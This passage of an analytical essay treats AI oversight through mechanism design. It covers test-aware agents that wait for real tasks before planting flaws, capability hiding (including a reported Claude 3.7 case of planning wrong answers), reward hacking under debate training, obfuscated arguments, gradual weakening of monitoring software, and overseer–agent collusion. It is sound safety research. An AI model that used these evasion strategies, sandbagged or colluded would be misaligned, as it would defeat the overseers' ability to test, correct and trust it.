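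If a strategic assistant cannot recognise tests and loses nothing by writing secure code, its best strategy is to plant a flaw in about one program in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, after which it plants about ten flaws in real use. With 10,000 tests, its chance of passing would still be about 37 per cent, but it would then plant only about one flaw. Chen and colleagues get much better detection from additional tests because their misaligned agent loses something each time it behaves well in real use, which gives it a reason to misbehave more often.

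If the assistant can sometimes be certain that a task is real, it can wait for such tasks and comply on all others. If it recognises 1 per cent of real tasks and never mistakes a test for one, it passes every test and still plants 100 flaws. In this example, waiting becomes the assistant's best plan once it can recognise about one real task in 1,000. With 10,000 tests, recognising one in 10,000 would be enough. Adding tests therefore makes the assistant more patient, because breaking the rules when unsure becomes more likely to end its chances. If instead the assistant can sometimes recognise tests but never real tasks, it will conclude that a task with nothing suspicious about it is probably real, and well-disguised tests can still catch it.

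An agent can behave differently under test without being able to plan. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues point to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from replicating fast, and measured their replication rate during particular episodes. The programs evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time.

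### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

The tests described so far measure what an agent would do. Developers also test what it can do, and use the results to decide how much freedom to give it. Tian distinguishes *monitoring*, which produces evidence about an agent's behaviour or character, from *verification*, which restricts the claims an agent can support. A test of ability is a one-sided form of verification, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues call this a one-sided imitation structure and compare it to certificates that the holder can withhold but not forge. A weak model that had seen the answers during training would be an exception, because it could pass without having the ability.

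The main result on testing extends the earlier example of a weaker and a stronger AI model to a whole range of capabilities. An agent's capability c is the highest action it can take, and its bias b depends on c in a way the designer knows. The ideal limit is the smaller of c and the usual best cap, 1 − b. A model will report honestly only if the limit never falls as the score rises, since otherwise it could earn a looser limit by scoring lower.

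Everything then depends on whether the ideal limit itself rises with capability. The table gives two of the cases that Bergemann and colleagues plot.

| Capability | Bias if it rises (0.4c − 0.1) | Ideal limit | Bias if it falls (0.5 − 0.4c) | Ideal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias falls with capability, the ideal limit rises all the way, so testing again works as well as full knowledge.

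If bias rises with capability, the strongest model should have a limit of 0.70, while a model with a capability of 0.75 should have a limit of 0.75. The strongest model can reduce its average loss from 0.072 to about 0.055 by posing as the weaker one. As in the two-model case, no way of using the scores then improves on a single limit for all models. If capabilities are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, that limit is about 0.75.

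In this example, ignorance raises the designer's loss from the strongest model only slightly, from 0.054 to about 0.055. The increase would be larger if bias rose more steeply.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider the case where models of middling capability are more biased than weak or very strong ones. The designer then gives the middle group a common limit and relaxes it for models that prove themselves very capable. But the designer has to know which of the three cases applies, and can't learn this from a capability score, because it doesn't measure bias.

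AI companies' policies may reward models for hiding dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all require stronger safeguards for models that score higher on tests of those capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also cite evidence that developers often fail to bring out hidden abilities, though some newer techniques succeed.

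Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test and had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then began to suspect that the real purpose was to test its honesty, and answered correctly. The designer got an accurate measure of the model's biology knowledge only because the model thought its honesty was being tested.

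### How well current models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which speculated mid-task in 2024 that somebody might be testing its attention. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to judge which came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

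Those models are now old, and *EvalDetectBench* extends the method to the tests that developers were using in 2026. It also finds two weaknesses in the earlier design. A question that brings out one model's ability to spot tests may not work on another, and scores depend on which model produced the transcripts. A difference between two models' scores may partly reflect the question the researchers asked.

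An average score is also a poor guide to the danger from an agent that waits to act until it is certain a task is real. A model that recognised 1 per cent of real tasks with certainty and guessed at the rest would score only 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Yet it could pass all 1,000 tests in the coding example and then plant 100 flaws. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how often a model is nearly certain that a task is real, and how often it is right in those cases.

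The system cards that companies publish about new models contain further evidence. According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports that the model often reasoned explicitly about the purpose of a test. A version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training. Claude Opus 5 can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but seldom mentions the distinction in more realistic tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. The decision was sound, but it depended on the model stating openly that it was being tested.

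A model that does not mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined the internal activity of several models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use in some of their layers. It also notes evidence that awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that the internal signals in open models persist when researchers rewrite the test material, so they are not just reactions to its format. Researchers could also change the signals directly, and a designer might one day do this to keep an agent from becoming confident that a task is real. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* cautions that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and having an internal signal that researchers can manipulate do not always occur together.

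Deterrence depends on whether an agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments on covert misbehaviour in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. Some of the models' good behaviour in such tests therefore comes from believing they are watched. This supports the theory of deterrence in one respect, since a model that believed the same thing in real use would presumably behave better there too. But a good test result may overstate how well the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

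The UK AI Security Institute has designed a way to find out which features of a test let a model recognise it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) starts with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code for ordinary work. Researchers summarise those tasks and run them again inside the testing software, then use the same software to stage opportunities to sabotage research. If a model can distinguish the original work from the repeated work, it must be reacting to the software, because the tasks are the same. If it can distinguish only the sabotage tasks, it must be reacting to their content. That is less of a problem if similar tasks occur in real use, because the model will react the same way there.

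Developers can also make the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) presents two techniques. In the first, the model that simulates the agent's surroundings drafts several possible next moves, revises them with advice from a copy of the model under test, and picks the one that looks most like real use. The second runs a coding agent inside the kind of software it would have in deployment. Each technique made the tests harder to recognise, and combining them worked better than either alone. The techniques also compared favourably with using the same computing power to run more tests, as the theory predicts when an agent can wait for a clear sign that a task is real.

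The first technique works best with a model that gives honest advice. A hostile model could leave out the flaws it relies on most to recognize a test, and the resulting test would look realistic to everyone except the agent. An independent model could give the advice instead, but it would have to be at least as good as the agent at spotting flaws in a test.

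## How a weaker overseer can check a stronger agent

An overseer can sometimes judge work that it could not have done itself, because checking an answer may take much less effort than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Computer scientists call the class of problems that are easy to solve P and the class whose answers are easy to check NP. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei draw a parallel with AI training, where a person who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one and reward it.

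Many of the claims a designer needs to check do not come with an answer of this kind. An agent can prove that a program is insecure by pointing to one flaw. No single fact proves that a program is secure, so an agent that reports finding no flaws has given the overseer nothing like 83 × 97 to check.

### Interactive proofs

An overseer can check far more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover succeeds if the statement is true, but no prover has more than a tiny chance of success if it is false.

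Suppose an overseer who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to her, and an agent claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the agent whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the agent can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. A run of 20 correct answers therefore convinces her, although she still cannot see the difference. A lying agent gains nothing from greater intelligence, because it cannot work out the result of a coin toss it never saw. The check still depends on a barrier that hides the swaps from the agent.

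The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, published by Adi Shamir in 1992, covers every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. The proof turns a calculation into polynomials. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at most once, so if the prover gives the wrong line and the verifier checks it at one of a million points chosen at random, the verifier misses the error at most one time in a million. More complicated polynomials can agree at more points, but still relatively few, so a single error anywhere in the calculation shows up at almost every point.

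This guarantee is ideal for AI control because it holds however capable the agent is. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results do not carry over directly, because they require a task with an exact mathematical description. Whether a contract clause is fair, for example, depends on human judgement, and nobody has a formula for fairness that a prover could turn into a polynomial.

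### Finding one wrong step in a million

An overseer can also check a long calculation by using a second agent. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with little computing power who gives the same job to several servers. The client is guaranteed to find the right answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one.

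Suppose two agents run the same million-step calculation from the same inputs and report different results. Their accounts must diverge somewhere. The referee asks each agent for the state of the calculation after 500,000 steps. If the two states match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee then asks about the midpoint of that half, and keeps halving until it finds a single step where the agents agree on the input but disagree on the output. This takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The referee carries out the disputed step itself to see which agent is wrong. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) notes that the referee's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would take about 30 rounds.

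The state of a large calculation may fill many gigabytes, so the agents send a short fingerprint of it, called a *hash*. The hash also stops an agent from changing its account later to suit the referee's questions. In the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the general protocol relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Unlike the test with the balls, this guarantee assumes a limit on what the agent can compute.

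*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI models. Its referee finds the training step at which two accounts diverge, then the operation within that step. Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The main difficulty is that different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so two honest agents may appear to disagree. Verde includes software that makes every chip use the same order, which added about 60 per cent to the computation for a small language model. That overhead is moderate compared with that of a cryptographic proof, which needs no second agent but takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

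The guarantee depends on one agent being honest. If both agents report the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle and accepts it. Two copies of one model might do this without planning to deceive, because they make the same mistakes.

The referee must also be able to check every step, which is reasonable for arithmetic. But these checks can establish only that a server ran the right program, not that the program was worth running. An AI model may compute every number in its network correctly and still recommend a harmful plan.

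### From calculations to arguments

Debate applies the same idea to questions that need human judgement. Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides who gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the agents are asked where the person should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The agent for Alaska objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person hears only one line of argument, but if each agent has chosen its best reply, that line is evidence about the arguments left out.

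To see how powerful this could be, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a simple, fast program. Alone, this judge can settle only questions in P. It can settle questions in NP if an agent shows it an answer to check. With two opposing agents, the first wins if it can make a statement x that leads the judge to side with it whatever reply y the second makes, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question and H is the judge. Each further exchange adds another ∃ and ∀ to the formula. If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE.

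A debate can let a weaker judge check a stronger agent's count of prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, 15 of them no greater than 50. Suppose an agent called Alice claims there are 26 and must split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she correctly counts 15 in the lower half, she has to claim 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice must split that count again. After about seven splits, she is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to see that 91 is 7 × 13.

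A single prover can also handle PSPACE, but Chen, Kalai and Xi explain that a second agent helps when the answer depends on human judgement. A debate can end with a question to a person, such as whether a particular clause is fair, and the theorem still holds. But the designer has to assume that the agents are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they think should be tested by experiment in each setting.

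### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power, so an honest agent can always find the lie. Real agents have limited computing power, so a dishonest agent can use an *obfuscated argument*, which divides a false claim into so many parts that neither side can tell which part is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no actual divisor. If only one assertion is false, an honest opponent who has to challenge one at random will choose a true one 999 times in 1,000 and lose the exchange.

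In this example the judge could run the quick test itself, but most subjects have no such test. The honest opponent could insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from the claim.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the work the honest agent has to do. In the original theory of debate, that agent might have to simulate another AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the question. In the paper's protocols, the number grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest agent is allowed exponentially many steps. The protocols also work for AI systems that act partly at random, which the original method for checking simulations could not handle. They suit tasks that the honest agent can work through in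 full, because it can then compare its own steps with its opponent's. They are less helpful when the honest agent knows that a conclusion is false but cannot retrace how its opponent reached it.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead gives every part a probability of being true, so it no longer has to find the false one. In the example, it could give each range 99.9 per cent. To win, the prover has to identify a part whose estimate is clearly wrong, which it cannot do if it does not know where the flaw is either. A dishonest agent therefore no longer benefits from a flaw that is hidden from both sides.

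However, the guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The claim about primes fails this condition because it is false if any one of the 1,000 parts is false. If the parts were independent, lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99.9 per cent would lower the probability that all hold to 37 per cent. Long arguments in which every step must hold are therefore still a problem.

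### Debate as a way of training models

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. Letting two agents compete over which pixels to reveal raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This was encouraging, but the agents could not misreport a pixel the way they could misstate a fact in an argument.

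A larger experiment from Google DeepMind tests debate between language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts serve as rewards. The danger is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to satisfy the judge without doing the task properly. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and never saw the correct answers. The researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

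In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution within a word limit. The judge gave eight verdicts on each problem. If six of them favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 74.7 per cent with debate. A solver rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The difference later in training matters more than this modest gain. In the baseline, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. A developer without correct answers to compare with would not know when to stop the baseline training. With debate, accuracy stayed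 close to its peak.

The experiment also shows how strongly rewards shape behaviour. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the critics learned to attack them because winning earned more reward. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode this instruction and the solver's accuracy recovered. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test, since a model that had acquired a harmful goal in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely following a prompt.

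In early trials without a word limit, debate did not make the critic honest. The critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to mislead the judge by default unless the designer restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in the study, but they also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

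The judge seems to have been the bottleneck. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it for that, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, reward hacking began sooner. Allowing the solver to reply to the critic then restored nearly all the accuracy of debate with the normal judge. This suggests that a designer can partly make up for a weak overseer by allowing more exchanges, at least when the overseer is not much weaker than the agent. Here the judge was not far behind the solver, since it could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own.

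A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, described by Kenton and colleagues, had less favourable results. Debate made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues point to one key difference, which is that the model in that experiment had almost mastered its easier problems before training began. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting how long it could reason. Both experiments used mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be harder to tell apart from merely persuasive ones in other subjects.

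People have their own weaknesses as judges. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This work did not test debate training, and the model was weak by current standards. But it is natural to defer to a source that is usually right, and more capable models will give people more reason to do so.

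### A monitor that knows the agent's motives but not the right answer

An overseer can use proofs and debates to check an agent's work regardless of what the agent wants. The weak monitor in the model of Bergemann and colleagues relies instead on knowing the agent's preferences. It knows how much a purchasing agent likes to overspend, but not θ, the right amount to spend on a given project.

As in the earlier example, suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1. Giving the monitor more power over the agent reduces the designer's loss if the agent has a bias of 0.3, but increases it if the agent is unbiased.

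| What the monitor can do | Designer's loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 | Designer's loss if the agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the agent | 0.090 | 0 |
| Set limits on its actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set its rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can only approve or refuse approves the biased agent, because refusing gives the monitor a larger loss. If it approves, every action is 0.2 higher than it would like, for a loss of 0.04. If it refuses, the action is always one half, for a loss of 0.093.

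If the monitor can set limits, it caps the biased agent's action at 0.9. It prefers slightly higher actions than the unbiased agent does, so it sets that agent a minimum of 0.2, which forces the agent to choose an action above θ whenever θ is below 0.2. If the monitor can set rewards, it subtracts 0.4 per unit of action from the biased agent's reward and adds 0.2 per unit to the unbiased agent's. Both agents then choose θ + 0.1, the monitor's ideal action.

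The best arrangement depends on how likely the agent is to be biased and how biased the monitor is. With this monitor, plain approval is best for the designer if the chance that the agent has a bias of 0.3 is below about 9 per cent. Limits are best between 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards are best above that. If the chance that the agent is biased is 5 per cent, the designer should let the monitor set rewards only when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, and should let it only approve or refuse when its bias is above about 0.08.

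### A menu of rewards

Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of rewards that lets the designer use what the monitor knows without adopting its preferences. The designer writes the menu, and the monitor can only choose an item from it. Each item contains the right charge for one possible bias of the agent, such as 0.6 per unit of action for a bias of 0.3. If the monitor chooses the item that matches the agent's true bias, the agent takes the right action. But if the agent's bias is 0.3, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would rather choose the item for a bias of 0.2, because the agent would then overshoot by 0.1, as the monitor wants.

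The designer can prevent this by adding two extreme actions to every item. In one version, the agent may choose only an action from 0 to 1 or one of the two extremes, −0.8 and 1.8. The designer sets the rewards so that an agent facing the right charge gains nothing from the extremes. An agent facing too low a charge will choose 1.8 whenever it would otherwise want to go above 1.

If the monitor chooses the item for 0.2, the agent jumps to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor gets its ideal action in the other 90 per cent of cases, but the jumps raise its average loss to 0.056, compared with 0.01 for an honest choice. The monitor therefore does best by choosing honestly, and the designer loses nothing. The designer needs only an upper limit on the monitor's bias to work out how extreme the added actions must be.

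However, under the menu, an honest mistake by the monitor has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor believes that the agent's bias is 0.2 when it is actually 0.3, the agent again jumps to 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The designer's loss is then 0.081, barely better than the 0.083 from not using the agent. If the monitor had set the rewards and made the same mistake, the loss would have been 0.04. A designer who doubts the monitor's accuracy may therefore prefer to let the monitor set the rewards, even though that arrangement looks worse in theory.

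The agent must also respond to the rewards. If an agent with a bias of 0.3 ignores them and obeys only the prohibitions, the designer loses 0.072, more than the 0.054 lost under the best cap. A saboteur is more dangerous because the menu deliberately leaves harmful actions available. It could cause an average loss of about 0.58 if its actions had to stay between 0 and 1, but 2.42 if it could also take the two extreme actions. The designer should therefore use the menu only where those extreme actions are tolerable.

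Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the monitor and the agent do not collude, although both would gain if the monitor understated the bias and the agent promised to avoid the extremes.

### Harm that comes late or from no single step

Refereed computation and debate reduce a large question to a small one that the overseer can answer, but some harm cannot be judged from one small question. Suppose an agent maintains the software that monitors it and makes 100 changes, each of which lowers the detection rate by 1 per cent of its current level. A reviewer might reasonably accept each change, but after all 100, the software would catch only about 37 per cent of what it caught before.

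For tasks with a series of actions, Irving and colleagues suggest holding a separate debate about each action. That could miss this kind of harm, because an honest critic might have no serious objection to any single change. A debate about all 100 changes would work better, since the critic could point to their combined effect. But somebody has to think of asking about the combination, and the judge has to understand it. In this example the designer could measure the detection rate from time to time, but a gradual loss is harder to measure when nobody knows beforehand what might be lost.

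Chen, Kalai and Xi show that a verifier needs only one untrusted prover and relatively few human judgements if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 judgements and would change only if at least 1 per cent of them were wrong. If that many are wrong, a random check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. But if one wrong judgement is enough to change the conclusion, the same check has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

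Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient interactive proofs in general for tasks that depend on human judgements, because a verifier may have to check every judgement on which the conclusion depends. Designers can make some tasks more robust to mistaken judgements by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. These methods don't remove the difficulty when a single detail can decide the answer, as when one clause makes a contract disastrous even though the other 9,999 are fair.

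When harm is delayed, the overseer may be unable to settle a dispute in time. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) formalizes this point for a referee who has to decide which of two AI models is more accurate. In one example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment. With two competing provers, one of them honest, the referee needs only one such experiment. But a dishonest prover can follow the procedure while pretending that its preferred model is always right, and the referee cannot refute it without seeing a case where that model is wrong.

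If an agent recommends a policy whose effects will appear in ten years, there may be no case today that the judge can check directly. A critic can still attack the agent's reasoning and compare its forecast with past events. The judge then has to decide how plausible the forecast is, which is a much weaker check than repeating one step of a calculation.

The same delay affects rewards. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer can apply their static theory to a long series of actions by treating the series as a single action and rewarding it as a whole. But the designer would have to wait for the outcome before deciding the reward, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The designer could instead ask the agent for forecasts that can be checked within months, and expand its authority only if they prove accurate. That would expose an incompetent agent, but an agent that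 planned to cause harm in the tenth year could make accurate forecasts until then.

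## Collusion between overseers and the agents they watch

Debate works only if the two agents want to beat each other, and the menu of rewards works only if the monitor has made no arrangement with the agent beforehand. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents, or between an agent and its overseer, against the designer. It can make both mechanisms fail.

Suppose an agent proposes a software change that weakens a company's security, and the overseer approves it. If the overseer noticed the flaw and kept quiet, because it expected something in return or wanted the agent to succeed, the two are colluding. If it missed the flaw because it learned from the same material as the agent, they share a blind spot. If the agent truthfully explained that another part of the system makes the flaw harmless, the overseer was honestly persuaded, and the designer would have approved the change too. The log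 contains an approval in all three cases, but better incentives help only against collusion, and a blind spot calls for a different overseer.

An overseer can collude without knowing of any violation. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish an agreement to misreport what supervision found from a payment made beforehand to stop supervising. An overseer that agreed not to look can truthfully say it found nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the designer can ignore the second type of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

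### What silence is worth

Jean Tirole brought collusion into the economic theory of organisations with *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He argues that coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. In the basic model, a supervisor can hide evidence against a worker but cannot forge it. The supervisor reports the evidence only if the reward for reporting exceeds what the worker can offer for silence.

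In the earlier inspection game, the agent gained 4 from a missed violation and lost 6 from a caught one, so once the overseer has found a violation, its silence is worth 10 to the agent. If the agent can transfer value to the overseer without loss, the designer has to offer the overseer more than 10 for a report. Raising the penalty from 6 to 36 let the designer inspect less often, but it also raises the value of silence to 40, and the reward for a report has to rise with it.

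Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work on law enforcement that proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion irrational, rather than trying to select honest ones. But a large reward encourages a different kind of collusion. If a report earns the overseer 11 and the agent's penalty is 6, the agent can commit a violation on purpose, let the overseer report it and share the reward. Together they gain 5. When they can transfer value freely, no reward solves the problem, because any reward large enough to induce the overseer to report is also larger than the agent's penalty.

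The designer therefore depends on side payments being wasteful. Suppose only 30 per cent of whatever one side gives up reaches the other. The overseer can then receive at most 3 from the agent for its silence, and would have to give up 20 to compensate the agent for a staged violation. Any reward between 3 and 20 prevents both deals.

AI models have no cash, but an agent might offer its overseer computing time, help with the overseer's own tasks, or silence when their roles are reversed, as happens when agents guard one another in a circle. Limiting what the two can do for each other makes such favors more wasteful. These limits don't help if the overseer shares the agent's goal, because it then benefits from the agent's success without needing a favor in return. If the overseer cares only about that goal, no reward will get it to report the agent.

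The agent can also threaten the overseer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a designer who relies on messages from an informed monitor when the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. If the designer suspends an agent only after a report, the suspension reveals that the overseer spoke. Occasionally suspending an agent that nobody has reported makes it harder to infer this from a suspension, but it also interrupts some honest work.

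### Why side deals fall through

Mechanism design usually assumes that agents can't make side deals. In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, Laffont and Martimort (1997) point out that the revelation principle, when applied to a group, assumes that private agreements are unenforceable or that the designer can prevent them at no cost. In their model, agents can communicate and collude, but each has information the others lack, which makes bargaining harder.

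Suppose an overseer earns 3 for reporting a violation, and its silence is worth either 10 or 4 to the agent, with equal probability. Only the agent knows which. If the overseer demands a bribe of 4, the agent always pays. If it demands 10, the agent pays half the time, and otherwise the overseer reports the violation and earns 3, for an average of 6.5. The overseer therefore demands 10, and half the deals fail even though both sides would have gained from a bribe between 3 and 4. An overseer that knew how much the agent valued silence would always demand a bribe the agent would accept, and would never report.

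An overseer that can read the agent's written reasoning is better at catching violations, but it also learns what the agent would offer it not to report them. If the overseer and the agent are copies of the same model, they may not need to bargain to collude, since each can guess what the other would accept.

The designer has more power over the agreements themselves. An agent that forgets everything after each task cannot return a favour, and an overseer assigned at random has little reason to expect to meet the same agent again. Both measures assume that the designer controls every channel between the models, but the Hugging Face agents communicated through one that nobody had authorised.

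It also matters when the overseer is appointed. Angelucci and Russo (2012) consider an organisation where nobody can verify information and side deals are possible both before and after the worker acts. They find that a supervisor is useful only if the organisation appoints it before the worker acts. A supervisor appointed afterwards can agree with the worker on whichever report pays them best, regardless of what the worker did, so the worker has no reason to behave well. This counts against relying on a model to review finished work when nobody can check its findings. The objection is weaker when the reviewer has to produce evidence, such as an unaltered log.

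Economists disagree about how much authority a supervisor should have. Angelucci and Russo find that letting the supervisor control pay is a mistake. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with line workers, if the collusion harms the organisation and the two sides have different information. How much authority to give depends on whether anyone can verify the supervisor's reports, so a designer should determine this before choosing an overseer's powers.

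### Planting violations to test the overseer

An overseer may also neglect its work without making a deal with the agent it watches. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to look.

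Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The same contract works for an overseer of AI agents. Suppose that inspecting a task takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of payment, and the designer plants a violation in 10 per cent of tasks. The designer pays 10 for correctly reporting a planted violation and 1.11 for correctly reporting clean work. An overseer that inspects every task earns an average of 2 per task, or 1 after subtracting its effort. It would also earn 1 by always answering "clean" or always answering "violation" without inspecting anything. Slightly higher payments make inspecting the best choice. If the designer plants violations in only 1 per cent of tasks, the payment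 for finding one has to rise to 100. Rare tests therefore need large rewards, just as rare inspections need large penalties, and Rahman acknowledges that payments may be limited in practice.

Rahman uses this idea to end the regress of guards watching guards. Even secret tests cannot detect some of a monitor's shortcuts. But an undetectable shortcut must produce the same reports as proper monitoring, whatever the workers do, so it still catches their violations and the designer can tolerate it. Under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions, the chain of shortcuts on shortcuts also ends, and no further guard is needed. This helps AI control because the designer needs to detect only harmful neglect, not every departure from instructions.

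The overseer must not know which violations the designer planted. In Rahman's main example, the owner sometimes secretly asks a worker to shirk, and the monitor has to discover this by watching. If the worker tells the monitor about each instruction, both can avoid all effort and still collect their pay. Rahman notes that keeping the secret remains an equilibrium, because such talk is not binding, but the contract gives neither a strong reason to keep it. Ann's arrangement is safer because she takes the money herself without any worker knowing. A designer can likewise alter an agent's work after the agent finishes it. The alteration can be harmless, as long as it is as hard to notice as a real violation.

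Airport security officials superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens to test whether the inspectors report them. Testing an AI overseer with planted violations has the same weakness as testing the agent, because an overseer that recognises a planted violation can report it and ignore the real ones.

Tests for collusion must also include some offers of a deal. A real violator might make the overseer such an offer, and if tests never included one, the overseer would know that the violation was real. Police forces have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would arrange paid protection. New York also placed honest officers inside corrupt groups as informants. There were few of them, but other officers could no longer be sure whom to trust.

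Another way to deter collusion is to reward the first party that reports it. The US Department of Justice does this with cartels by giving immunity to the first company that comes forward. Similarly, a designer could promise that the first model to disclose a deal will keep its permissions. The offer should work best with models that reason differently, because copies in the same position are likely to make the same choice and may all keep quiet.

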